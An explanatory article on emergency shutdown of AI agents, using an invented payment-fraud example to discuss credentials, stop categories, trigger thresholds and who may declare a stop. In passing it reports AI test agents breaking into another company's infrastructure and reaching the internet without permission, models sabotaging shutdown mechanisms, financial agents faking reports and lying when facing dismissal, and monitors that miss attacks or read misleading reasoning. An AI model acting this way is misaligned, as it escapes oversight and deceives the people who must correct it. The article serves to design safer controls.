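# Emergency shutdown of AI agents and tools

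## What it means to stop an AI agent in an emergency

In an emergency stop, someone orders an AI agent halted before anyone fully knows the cause of the problem, because waiting is likely to do more harm than stopping. An agent is an AI model together with the program that lets it carry out multi-step tasks with little human supervision. Stopping one usually means both shutting it down and cutting off its access to its tools, the outside services (such as a mailbox, a database or a payment gateway) it uses to act.

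Emergency stops are much older than AI. The US Congress required continuous brakes on interstate trains in 1893, and factory machines have red stop buttons built to international standards. An agent is harder to stop than a train because its work may run across several programs, accounts and companies, and no single control stops all of it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. In *The Law of Stop*, Oren Perez (2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None of them fully covers how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when operation may resume.

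### The parts of an agent

In an invented example, a wholesaler has handed its purchasing to an agent with two helper agents. One edits supplier records, and the other sends payments of €4,000 each, one a minute. Their tools are a mailbox, a supplier database, a payment gateway and a task scheduler. At 14:00 a clerk sees an unknown bank account in a supplier's record. Of the day's 60 payments, 20 have settled (€80,000), 25 are in transit (€100,000) and 15 are queued (€60,000). Nobody knows yet why the record shows that account. The supplier may have changed banks, a forged email may have reached the mailbox, or the record-editing helper may have made a mistake.

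On its own, an AI model only produces output. In Perez's example, the model emits a request to send an email, and a program with access to the account sends it. Engineers often call this program the harness. It passes the model's requests to tools, which accept them because the harness presents a credential (a password, key or token that lets it use an account). The agent can also delegate a task, and some of the authority to carry it out, to another agent, which may have its own harness and credentials.

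Any of these parts can keep running after the others stop. In USA Today's September 2026 explainer on AI kill switches, Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, compared the model to an actor and the harness to the stage around it. If the connection to OpenAI's model fails, the harness can call Anthropic's or a Chinese one and continue. Nguyen concluded that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a stop, since a harness may be 20 or 30 lines of code running anywhere. That seems right for a harness whose location and accounts nobody knows. But the wholesaler's agents run on known machines and spend from the company's own account, so Perez's more relaxed view holds for them. The program is conventional software, and people can stop it by revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model produces.

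The same division between model and program makes it somewhat less worrying that a model might resist being switched off. A plan to resist takes effect only when the program executes it, so a stop that works through permissions the agent cannot alter does not depend on knowing how often models resist. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, with more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs. In a benchmark built from ordinary, benign scenarios, the rate of shutdown resistance was about 16%. The experiments are stylised, and nobody has real-world rates.

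If the wholesaler's IT staff end only the purchasing agent's process at 14:00, and the payment helper runs as a separate process, the helper keeps sending €4,000 a minute. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this hazard, in which a supervising agent has stopped but its helpers keep running unseen, and recommends passing the interruption on to the helpers. Ending the helpers' processes as well is better but still incomplete, because the scheduler may hold jobs from earlier in the day and 25 payments have already gone out.

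Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, use the word "carrier" for anything that keeps an agent's authority alive after the process that started it: a delegated credential, a queue record, a timer, a reservation, a retry record. They go through the usual signs of a successful stop and set out what each leaves open:

- The exit of a process shows that one process has ended.
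- An acknowledged cancellation shows that a task service accepted or attempted a cancellation. The Model Context Protocol and A2A, two standards for connecting agents to tools and to one another, both treat cancellation as a cooperative step, with no guarantee that all the underlying work has ceased.
- A revoked token no longer works under the issuer's rules, but a second credential derived from it may, and so may a job that the receiving service accepted earlier and no longer checks.

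In their counterexample, an operator sees all three signs, but a message already in a queue still turns a reservation into a completed action. In their test suite, an already scheduled action went through in both runs that used cancellation alone, and in the single run that retired the authority at its source but put no barrier at the receiving end. The runs with a barrier there blocked the action. The suite is small and involves no real outside provider, so it shows that this failure can happen but not how often it does.

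*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) is more hopeful about revocation. Under the contractual scheme it proposes, revoking an agent's authority invalidates every credential derived from it, down the whole chain of helpers. The tokens would then stop working, provided that every service checks them at the moment of use, but a payment that the gateway has already accepted would be unaffected. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), what revocation can prevent depends on how far an operation has progressed. In the wholesaler's case, revocation at 14:00 can stop the 15 queued payments but not the 20 that have already settled.

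### Emergency stops and their neighbours

Machinery engineers have a settled definition of an emergency stop. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard on emergency stop functions, defines an emergency as a hazardous situation "needing to be urgently ended or averted" and requires that a single human action be enough to start the stop. The stop overrides all other functions and stays in force until a person resets it, and resetting it does not restart the machine. The standard also requires that the person deciding whether to press the button not have to consider the effects, which engineers are supposed to have considered beforehand.

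Few agents can meet this last requirement today. Halting the wholesaler's payments may delay 15 honest invoices, and nobody designed the system to prevent that. The definition for agents therefore has to keep a comparison between the harm of stopping and the harm of waiting. If the clerk phones the supplier first and the call takes 15 minutes, the queue will be empty and another €60,000 will have gone. If the clerk stops the agents and the new account turns out to be genuine, some suppliers will be paid late. The definition for agents is also wider than the ISO one in that an authorised automatic system may carry out the stop without waiting for a person. Perez argues that the safest arrangement is sometimes a machine that stops itself and only then summons a person.

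Public debate tends to use "kill switch" for several different measures. USA Today calls the term a catch-all for any guardrail that could prevent or disrupt unwanted action by agents, from restraints built into chips to human approval of each access.

A pause stops an agent but keeps its place and its credentials, so it can resume immediately. A throttle slows the agent down but leaves it running. The payment helper might send one payment every ten minutes, which gives the operator more time but still puts €4,000 at risk with each payment. Either can be a sensible first move when the evidence is weak. In a routine shutdown, the operator chooses the time and knows the reason, and the agent normally finishes its current work first.

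Unlike an emergency stop, a product recall takes a product away from everyone who has it, generally because of a defect in the product itself, regardless of what any particular copy is doing. The closest recent parallel in AI came in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

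A moratorium on development is even further from an emergency stop, because it concerns systems that nobody has built yet. Perez makes this distinction about the proposals of September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to pace the development of its most capable models. Such proposals don't address how to stop a system already in operation. The wholesaler's helper would still send its 14:00 payment even if every AI company had agreed to a moratorium a minute earlier.

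### Three ways to stop a machine

A stop can be abrupt or orderly, and it can leave the power on or off. *EN 60204-1* (2018), the European edition of IEC 60204-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard on the electrical equipment of machines, uses these distinctions to sort stops into three categories. The standard does not address AI, so the two right-hand columns below are an analogy.

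| Stop category | On a machine | Nearest stop for an agent | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Immediate removal of power from the parts that produce movement | End every process and withdraw every credential at once | The payment helper loses the gateway in the middle of whatever it is doing |
| 1 | A controlled stop with the power on, then removal of power | Refuse new tasks, bring the current step to a defined end, then withdraw credentials | The helper completes or cancels the payment it is entering, starts no other, and loses access |
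| 2 | A controlled stop with the power left on | Halt the agent and leave its credentials valid, as in a pause | The helper sits idle and could resume at once |

According to a note in the standard, removing power can be enough if it removes only what produces torque or force, for example by declutching. The machine's controls can therefore stay on. The equivalent for an agent is to cut its access to tools. The wholesaler could leave a model running, perhaps to preserve evidence, as long as nothing it produces can reach the gateway.

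Under EN 60204-1, an emergency stop must be category 0 or category 1, and a risk assessment of the machine determines which. The exception is when cutting the power would itself create a danger. The machine may then make a controlled stop and stay powered, but something must monitor it and cut the power if the machine does not stay stopped. *Stop Categories*, a guide from the robot maker Universal Robots, describes a category 2 stop, in which the robot stands still but its drives remain live. A paused agent with a working payment credential is in much the same condition. By the machinery rule, a pause alone would not normally qualify as an emergency stop, and an operator who relied on one would at least need a separate monitor that could cut the agent's access.

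Choosing between an abrupt stop and an orderly one is harder. Both aim for a safe state, in which the halted system causes no further harm and can stay that way unsupervised. Perez points out that a chemical plant cannot simply be switched off, because an abrupt halt may release the heat and pressure that the running process holds in check. Some agent workflows pose a similar problem on a small scale. A half-finished change to a supplier's record, for example, may be worse than either the old record or the new one. This favours an orderly stop (category 1). However, an orderly stop usually relies on the agent's own program to wind down the work, and that program may be at fault. If the wholesaler suspects that an intruder controls the payment helper, it should not let the helper keep its credentials during the wind-down.

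Stopping an AI agent, unlike stopping a machine, may not halt work it has already started. Once a press loses power and comes to rest, it does no further damage. The 25 payments in transit are already with the gateway and the banks, which will continue to process them under any of the three categories of stop.

### Perez's four questions

The points above concern what a stop does to the system. Whether a stop happens at all also depends on people and rules, which Perez divides into four questions that anyone planning how to stop an agent has to answer.

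1. What can be stopped? Perez's term is "technical affordances", and it takes in where the stop acts, how fast it works and what damage it may do on the side.
2. Who may stop it, under what conditions, and against whose objection? This is "interruption authority".
3. What evidence is enough? Perez calls these signals "epistemic triggers".
4. Whose knowledge counts when people start, confirm or contest a stop? This is "epistemic standing".

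The four questions are easy to answer for an escalator: it has a stop button, anyone present may press it in an emergency, the danger is in plain view, and recognising it takes no expertise. These conditions make a stop possible, but someone still has to act. On 27 February 2026, a man lay caught at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, while riders walked past for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the machine. The man died ten days later.

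The company that develops the model, the company that deploys the agent and the company that runs the computers can each stop only part of an AI agent. The firm that runs the system largely decides for itself whether there is enough evidence to justify a shutdown, and the system may have corrupted that evidence.

Perez also had two language models from different laboratories code some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, of which he kept 1,213. In about 80% of those, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but did not happen, informational, economic and societal harms mostly lacked a legal or institutional element, while physical harms and incidents with agentic systems mostly lacked technical capacity. The exact percentage may be imprecise because language models did the coding. The split is still a good reason to keep the first two questions separate, since a new legal power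 to halt agents achieves little where nobody has the means to halt them.

The wholesaler has fairly good means of stopping the agents. It can revoke its own credentials at the payment gateway, end both helpers and clear the scheduler, though it cannot recall money from the banks by itself. The evidence is one unfamiliar account number. No one person has all the relevant knowledge. The clerk knows the supplier, the IT staff can find out which agent changed the record, and the bank can see where the money went. At 14:00 only the clerk has noticed anything, and the clerk may well have no access to the payment gateway.

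## What evidence justifies an emergency stop

At 14:00 the wholesaler's clerk has one unfamiliar account number and no explanation for it. Whether that is enough to halt the payments depends on the wholesaler's trigger, which is the evidence it accepts as sufficient for a stop. If the wholesaler has not set its triggers in advance, the clerk has to decide on the spot how much evidence is enough.

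A trigger can be a fixed threshold, a measurable limit that needs no interpretation. The wholesaler might halt any payment above €1,000 to an account that changed in the past day. Aviation has a more developed example. *Guidance for Identifying Unstable Approach with Flight Data* (2022), from the European flight-data programme Data4Safety, sets out twelve criteria for finding unstable approaches in flight records. In an unstable approach, the aircraft comes in to land too high, too fast, out of line or wrongly configured. A descent faster than 1,200 feet per minute counts as a deviation only if it lasts five seconds. An approach is unstable if it has three deviations above 500 feet or one below. Limits that were easier to exceed, such as 1,000 feet per minute for three seconds, produced many false positives.

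A person's judgment can also trigger a stop. The clerk may know that this supplier's bookkeeper always phones before changing anything, which nobody would have thought to write into a threshold. People can catch problems the designers did not foresee, but they are slow, and they must be willing to be wrong in front of colleagues.

The remaining kind is an alarm, raised by a monitor, that stops the agents unless a person shows within a set time that it is false. An ordinary alarm leaves the agents running if nobody responds.

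### A rule for stopping now or checking first

Simple arithmetic helps to decide how sensitive a trigger should be. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, h the harm per minute while the agents run, t the minutes needed to find out whether the danger is real, and c the harm from a needless stop.

If the wholesaler lets the agents run while it checks, it loses h × t when the danger is real and nothing when it is not. Waiting therefore costs p × h × t on average. If the wholesaler stops first, it loses c when the danger turns out to be imaginary, which has probability 1 − p. The cost of stopping for a real danger drops out of the comparison, because the wholesaler would have to stop the agents anyway, only later. It should stop now if

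p × h × t > (1 − p) × c

Suppose the clerk puts p, the probability that something is wrong, at 0.3 and thinks that, if something is wrong, one payment in five is going to the wrong account. At one €4,000 payment a minute, h, the expected loss per minute if something is wrong, is €800. Finding out takes 30 minutes, new invoices keep the queue full, and a needless stop costs €2,000 in late fees and staff time. The expected cost of waiting is 0.3 × 800 × 30 = €7,200, and the expected cost of stopping is 0.7 × 2,000 = €1,400, so the wholesaler should stop the payments.

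Solving for p gives the lowest probability that justifies a stop, c ÷ (h × t + c), which here is 2,000 ÷ 26,000, or about 7.7%. The clerk can therefore be 90% sure that the new account is legitimate and still be right to halt the payments. The threshold rises to about 14% if nothing joins the 15 payments already queued, because the harm then ends at 14:15. It rises to 33% if one phone call can settle the matter in five minutes, so at p = 0.3 the clerk should make the call first.

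### Cases that strain the rule

Nobody at 14:00 can say whether p is 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5, but the clerk only has to judge whether it is above 7.7%, and all three figures are. This uncertainty matters more when the evidence comes from the agent itself. Perez describes a case study in which financial agents facing dismissal faked profit reports, overwrote the raw data and denied having done so. The purchasing agent's assurance that the account is genuine should therefore leave p roughly where it was. The supplier and the bank are better sources.

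The rule also measures harm in euros per minute, which suits recoverable losses. If the bank can recover half of the misdirected money, h halves and the threshold rises to about 14%. But deleting the only copy of the company's records causes a single loss, which may happen before anyone finds out. If that loss is €10 million, using it in place of h × t lowers the threshold for p to 0.02%, and the wholesaler would be stopping its agents all day. An emergency stop is the wrong tool for actions like this, and the operator should instead require a person's approval before the agent can act. Perez recommends such gates for systems that nobody can be sure of stopping from the inside.

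An abrupt stop sometimes does damage whether or not the alarm was real. If d is the damage it adds over an orderly stop later, the wholesaler should stop when p × h × t exceeds (1 − p) × c + d. For example, if halting the payment helper in mid-batch corrupts the ledger and the repair costs €6,000, stopping costs €7,400 and waiting costs €7,200, so the wholesaler should hold off or find a gentler way to stop.

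Pilots face this problem when they consider a go-around, in which they abandon a landing, climb away and try again. Airlines require one when an approach is unstable. But Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, note that loss of control is a greater risk during a go-around than in other phases of flight, and crews reported a potentially hazardous outcome in one go-around in ten. Crews should therefore go around only when continuing is the greater risk. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Unstable Approaches Continued to Landing* (2026) treats the go-around as the normal response, and a captain who continues should be able to identify a specific hazard that makes going around worse. Schedule pressure and low confidence in the manoeuvre do not count. Operators of agents could likewise stop a suspect agent by default, and expect anyone who keeps it running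 to be able to name the damage that stopping it would do.

Drift is harder to deal with. An agent takes small, sensible-looking steps that add up to unacceptable behavior, though no single step would justify a stop. Perez considers this the common failure in realistic settings. Say the purchasing agent corrects a supplier's address, shortens its payment terms, splits an invoice and then skips a routine confirmation. Suppose p starts at 1% and each step is twice as likely if something is wrong as if all is well. Each step alone would raise p only to about 2%. But if the steps are independent pieces of evidence, they successively raise it to about 2%, 4%, 7.5% and 14%, and the fourth step justifies a stop. A monitor that examines one action at a time would miss this, so the trigger has to use the accumulated evidence.

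Some evidence suggests that a monitor can detect violations before they occur. Perez cites a study by Dhodapkar and Pishori in which a simple monitor detected 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance. Whether such a monitor should have the power to stop agents also depends on how often it flags harmless runs.

People can miss an accumulation of signals too. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission in late May, about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know about the message board, and nobody was in a position to consider all the signals together. OpenAI now thinks that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response, although such signals always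 look clearer in hindsight.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

In August 2026 OpenAI announced a rule similar to an alarm that stops agents unless someone clears it. Automated monitors scan the models' actions and their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes as it works. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The most severe alerts page responders at any hour. OpenAI expects the responders to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive.

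The rule rightly requires a pause when there is doubt. On 19 July, a security tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In between, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. If the new rule had covered that alert, the pause would have been due by 13:03.

But the agents keep running while the responders decide. At the wholesaler's €800 a minute, half an hour to notify and half an hour to check would cost €48,000 if the danger were real. Where a pause causes little disruption, as is probably true of most test runs, it makes more sense to pause first and investigate afterwards.

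The rule also still depends on a person acting, so an evaluation keeps running if paged staff do not respond. OpenAI is working on a way to terminate evaluations automatically when staff do not respond within a short period, and its stated end goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

How much the rule achieves depends on the monitors. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably flattering, because OpenAI made it after using its investigation to improve its monitoring for exactly these behaviours. The text that the monitors read may also be unreliable. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes research, some of it from Anthropic, showing that a chain of thought does not always reflect a model's real goals. Jakub Pachocki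 of OpenAI replied that the company had designed its training to reduce the chance of models learning to hide their intentions in their chains of thought.

### A clear rule that pilots rarely follow

Pilots almost never follow the go-around policy, even though it is very clear. Blajev and Curtis report that about 3.5 to 4% of approaches are unstable and that only about 3% of those end in the required go-around. The underlying studies are more than a decade old, but the Civil Aviation Authority reported in August 2026 that the number of unstable approaches continued to a landing was rising. Its data for 2024–2025 suggest that continuing an unstable approach makes a later adverse event, most often a hard or deep landing or a tail strike, 80 to 100 times more likely.

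Most of these landings still end uneventfully, and crews and airlines take each one as proof that the margin was acceptable, so the habit persists. If an agent behaves oddly for a week without losing money, its operator is likely to reason the same way.

Blajev and Curtis drew on a survey of 2,340 pilots, who did not see the go-around criteria as realistic. Managers were largely disengaged from the problem. Blajev and Curtis concede that existing guidance may call for go-arounds on approaches that carry very little risk, which supports the pilots' view. People stop obeying a trigger that fires when nothing is wrong, so a limit set very low for safety can fail to protect anyone.

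A prompt from someone else seems to help pilots decide to go around. The Flight Safety Foundation, which commissioned the study, reports that pilots who had gone around were four times as likely as those who had continued to say that another crew member typically prompted go-arounds. This is a correlation based on pilots' memories, so it proves little by itself. Blajev and Curtis also think automated alerts could be the most effective way to improve these decisions, but they don't propose an automatic go-around and would leave the decision to the pilot.

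### Should the stop be automatic?

The case for automatic intervention is stronger for agents than for aircraft. Agents work at night and send payments faster than anyone can review them, and halting a payment queue is much safer than making an aircraft climb when it is close to the ground. An automatic stop also works when the person on duty is asleep or reluctant to act. Who may switch on or overrule such a system is a separate question.

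False alarms are a good objection to automatic stops when the monitor is poor or the stop is expensive, but they don't rule out automatic stops in general. Suppose that fraud strikes the wholesaler on one working day in a thousand, and that a monitor catches 90% of it but also fires on 2% of days without fraud. Only about 4% of its alarms are then real, which is below the 7.7% threshold, so the alarm alone should not stop the agents. If the monitor fires on 1% of days without fraud, about 8% of its alarms are real, and an automatic stop is barely worthwhile. At the wholesaler's costs, automatic stops break even at twelve needless stops for every real one. If the stop holds back only payments to recently changed accounts and a needless one costs €200, the break-even point rises to 120.

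Monitors also miss attacks and cost money to run. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports a test of Anthropic's monitoring on 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed half of them in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. An automatic stop therefore has to supplement human judgment, and the absence of an alert is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at roughly 20%.

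Alarm fatigue is a more serious problem for a system like OpenAI's, in which people can clear the alarm. After ten false alarms, a responder may clear the eleventh without looking. Perez notes that people become less vigilant when a process rarely needs intervention, and that models in sabotage experiments succeeted partly because the human evaluators had become inattentive and trusting. A fully automatic stop doesn't entirely solve this, since tired staff can restart the agents just as carelessly. It would help to follow aviation in requiring several signals when there is time and only one when there is not. It would also help to make whoever clears an alarm write down a specific reason.

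Attackers can also exploit a trigger. Someone who knows the wholesaler's threshold could send one forged change-of-account email every morning and, at €2,000 a stop, cost it €10,000 a week. Perez recounts a documented case in which a stranger changed his display name to the owner's and ordered an agent to delete its files, hand over its administrator rights and shut down. The agent obeyed without checking who he was. One case doesn't show how common this is, but it does show that the program should verify who is sending a stop command, and that a stop should only withhold access, never delete anything or transfer control.

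A forged email is also evidence that someone is attacking the wholesaler, so a stop it triggers is not entirely needless. The worst response would be to raise the threshold for stopping any payment, because the attacker may be waiting for that. It would be better to hold only the payments to the supplier named in the email and let the rest go out.

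## Who may declare a stop inside the companies that run the agents

At 14:00 the wholesaler's clerk has good grounds to halt the payments, since a 30% chance of fraud is well above the 7.7% threshold, but may have no right to do so. Declaring authority is the recognised right to put an emergency stop into force. Anyone with the right passwords has the technical ability to stop an agent, whether or not they have declaring authority. Someone who only has the right to recommend a stop must put the case to a person who can declare one.

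The power to recommend a stop, the authority to declare it and the ability to carry it out can easily belong to three different people. For example, the clerk might be allowed to recommend a stop and the finance manager to declare it, while only an IT administrator can revoke the payment credential. If the clerk takes ten minutes to find the manager and the manager takes five to reach the administrator, all 15 queued payments will have gone out. Perez accepts that one party may have the authority and another the ability, provided that something connects them. At the wholesaler, this could be a button that lets the manager revoke the credential directly.

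### How often authority is missing

Perez's study of AI incidents also shows how often authority, rather than ability, was lacking. He used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms that a nonprofit maintains. Its May 2026 edition held 1,480 incidents. He set 80 aside to develop his coding rules, and Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex each coded the other 1,400 without seeing the other's answers. He then dropped 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213. Nobody stopped the system in 972 of them. The other 241 stops came from these sources:

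| What stopped the system | Stops | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A company's own decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 | 32% |
| An administrative or executive order | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 | 14% |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 | 13% |

In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, a stop was available and nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126. For agentic systems, however, technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases.

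Authority still matters for agents like the wholesaler's. Only six of those 30 cases involved software agents, while 15 involved vehicles and eight involved robots. A car that cannot detect a hazard in time lacks the technology to stop, whereas the wholesaler has the technology but its clerk isn't authorized to use it.

"Authority" in the study also mostly means a legal power or duty to make someone stop. The 506 cases are therefore better evidence of what powers outsiders lack than of how a company should divide authority among its staff. The 340 unused stops are more relevant to that question, because somebody could have acted.

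The two models agreed on whether AI was central to the harm in 91% of incidents, on what stopped the system in 80%, and on whether a stop was feasible in 60%. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32. Kappa tends to be low when most cases fall into one category, as they do here. Still, 0.32 is weak, and the split between 340 and 632 incidents depends on the judgment of feasibility. The models put 273 of the 972 incidents on different sides of that split. There is no agreement figure for the split between missing authority and missing technology. Perez also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five.

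The count of 506 cases lacking authority is the least reliable figure. The coding rules automatically count harm from AI-generated content spread through platforms, such as deepfakes, as a lack of authority. Claude cited that rule in 331 of the 506 cases. Perez calculates that reversing the 78 cases that the rule decided after the models disagreed would lower the share of cases lacking authority from 80% to 68%. Recoding all 331 as technical would lower it to about 28%. He acknowledges that some readers would classify many of these cases differently.

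The finding that most incidents had no stop is more reliable. Among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, 82.6% had no stop. But the database collects things that went wrong and would rarely include a stop that prevented harm, so companies probably stop their systems more often than this suggests. The definition of a stop is also a little hard to follow. It includes Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after a car killed a pedestrian, but not a shopping mall's withdrawal of its security robots days after one ran into a child.

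### Four ways to allocate the authority

A company can let anyone present declare a stop, as on an escalator. The person who sees the danger can then act immediately. This makes needless stops more likely, but it also makes missed stops more likely, because everyone may leave the decision to somebody else, as riders did when an escalator at Davis station fatally trapped someone. Perez reports that Boston's transit authority then ran a campaign telling riders to press the stop button. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July 2026, someone stopped it within about two minutes. This single case suggests that people have to know the decision is theirs.

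A named duty officer has no such doubt, can train for the job, and will decide similar cases alike. But the decision then depends on one person, who may be asleep or may explain the warning away. In 2014, control room staff at a DuPont plant in Texas attributed a series of pressure alarms to a familiar problem with condensate, and a gas release linked to the alarms killed four workers. An officer who reports to the team running the agents also has a reason to delay a stop.

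Requiring two people to agree protects against a rash or malicious stop, but makes late and missed stops more likely. Suppose each person recognises a real danger 80% of the time, sees danger in 10% of the cases where there is none, and judges independently of the other. As before, the danger is real with probability 0.3, missing it costs €24,000 (€800 a minute for 30 minutes), and a needless stop costs €2,000.

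| Rule | Real dangers missed | False dangers that cause a stop | Expected cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either person may stop | 4% | 19% | €554 |
| One named person decides | 20% | 10% | €1,580 |
| Both must agree | 36% | 1% | €2,606 |

At these costs, the wholesaler should let either person stop the payments. If a needless stop costs more than about €18,300, the ranking reverses and requiring both to agree becomes the cheapest rule. However, the calculation assumes that the two people judge independently, which makes the either-person rule look better than it is. Two people looking at the same misleading screen tend to make the same mistake, and each may wait for the other to act.

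An automatic system avoids delay and reluctance, but it repeats the same error whenever the same conditions arise. TechTarget therefore recommends keeping a manual button as a last resort for faults that the automatic responses miss. Whoever approved the system's rule should also be accountable for what the system does. Switching the monitor off or raising its limits while the agents run has much the same effect as restarting them after a stop, so it should need the same level of approval.

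Attackers can target an automatic stop. In 2017 investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. The attackers had designed it to reprogram the controllers meant to bring the plant to a safe state. According to Perez, it was discovered only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

A company can give different people authority over different kinds of stop. *Distributed Kill Switch*, a practice guide based on a Gartner talk from May 2026, suggests letting many people make small stops but only a few make large ones. The clerk could hold payments to one supplier, the duty officer could halt all payments, and shutting down the whole purchasing system could require two managers. The guide's only corporate example is a Chinese electronics firm that lets any employee stop a workflow, but nobody has independently confirmed the claimed benefits. The guide also sensibly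 warns that untrained staff may stop agents constantly or never learn that they can.

### Why stopping should need less authority than restarting

The case for making it easier to stop agents than to restart them has five premises:

1. The person who first sees the danger is often junior, like the clerk.
2. Waiting for approval is expensive. At the wholesaler each minute costs 0.3 × €800 = €240 on average, against €1,400 for stopping without approval. Even a manager who never makes a mistake is not worth waiting for if approval takes more than about six minutes.
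3. The company can correct a needless stop by restarting the agents, but it may never recover a payment that has settled.
4. Once the agents are halted, there is time to investigate. Requiring a senior person's approval to restart costs only some further delay.
5. A mistaken restart brings back the original danger, possibly with an intruder who has now seen how the company reacts.

If all five premises hold, a low bar for stopping and a high one for restarting will lead to smaller losses than equal bars. The restart conditions should specify what the person approving a restart must see. The third premise is the most likely to fail, because some stops do lasting damage or cannot be reversed. Escalators, refineries and a cryptocurrency protocol show how the answer changes when that premise fails.

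Anyone may stop an escalator, because stopping it is usually safe and restarting it is simple. Perez reports that London's railway byelaws control misuse by fining people who activate an emergency system "without reasonable cause".

Refineries and chemical plants can be dangerous to shut down abruptly, so US federal rules leave emergency shutdowns to qualified operators. Other workers have only the right to refuse work they reasonably believe would kill or seriously injure them. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California changed its rules so that any refinery employee may recommend a partial or complete shutdown because of a process safety hazard, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. This lets the operator learn of hazards that other employees notice, without letting one mistaken employee shut down the plant.

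Someone who can only recommend a stop may get no response. On modern trains, a passenger alarm pulled between stations alerts the driver but does not apply the brakes. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, smoke filled a carriage and passengers pulled the alarm. They saw little or no response, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track. If the wholesaler lets the clerk only recommend a stop, it should acknowledge the recommendation at once and automatically halt the payments if the duty officer has not answered within, say, five minutes.

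MakerDAO, a lending system run by programs on a blockchain, let holders of its voting token, MKR, start an emergency shutdown by a vote. A minority could also start one without a vote by depositing enough MKR in a program called the Emergency Shutdown Module. MakerDAO issued Dai, a token meant to be worth one dollar. A shutdown closed the whole system and let holders exchange their Dai for the assets behind it, though MakerDAO's *The Emergency Shutdown Process for Multi-Collateral Dai (MCD)* warns that they might receive less than a dollar for each.

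The module destroyed each deposit immediately, so the first people to act would lose their stake even if too few others joined them. The same document puts the required total at 50,000 MKR. That total evidently rose later, because MakerDAO's *Raise the ESM Minimum Threshold, MKR Vesting, Adjust the lid Parameter* (2022) proposed increasing it from 100,000 to 150,000. Representatives who voted with other people's MKR could not deposit it, according to *Setting the Emergency Shutdown Module (ESM) Threshold*. *Emergency Shutdown Module*, another project's documentation for its own version, describes using it to defeat a malicious majority or respond to a critical bug.

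Requiring a stake deters people who would stop the system on a whim. But it also excludes anyone who sees the danger and has no money, and it does not deter an attacker who would gain more from the shutdown than the stake is worth. Destroying the stake makes most sense when the people who can stop the system are anonymous, and so cannot be penalized later, and when the stop is final. The wholesaler's clerk is not anonymous and the clerk's stop is not final, so it would make no sense to charge the clerk a week's wages for pressing the button.

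### Misuse and sabotage

People abuse stops that are easy to use, which is the obvious objection to them. Perez cites a British train operator, Greater Anglia, that recorded 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay. Washington's transit authority avoided publicising its escalator stop buttons because it worried about pranksters. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

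When anyone in a railway station can press a stop button, it may be impossible to find out who did. But an employee normally has to log in to halt an agent, so the company knows whom to ask. It can therefore reasonably let staff stop an agent first and explain later, as *Distributed Kill Switch* recommends, with a review of every stop and no automatic punishment. Any penalty should be for stopping an agent without reasonable cause. If the company also punished honest mistakes, staff would quickly learn to say nothing. Who should pay for such mistakes is a question of liability.

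Sabotage is a harder problem, because someone using a stolen account has no reason to fear a review. The damage may also be well above the usual €2,000. If the wholesaler runs another agent that checks payments for fraud, an intruder could halt that agent first and then send the forged invoices. The argument from the third premise doesn't work for a protective agent, because the harm done while it is off may be permanent. Stopping such an agent should require the duty officer's approval, and the payments it checks should stop at the same time.

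### Checking who gave the order

*Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 paper by Natalie Shapira and colleagues, describes the agent that obeyed an impostor's shutdown order. According to Perez, the agent decided who its owner was mainly from the display name and the tone of the conversation. Better instructions might have made it more suspicious, but the more basic mistake was letting the agent decide who its owner was.

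Perez would require checking who is giving the order and whether that person may order this particular stop. Both checks, and the means of carrying out the stop, should be independent of the agent, which should be unable to disable the mechanism or decide whether a valid order binds it. TechTarget likewise advises keeping the controls outside the agent's reasoning. At the wholesaler, the clerk would log in and press a button. A separate program would confirm that clerks may hold one supplier's payments and would tell the gateway to refuse them, without sending the purchasing agent a message it could misjudge.

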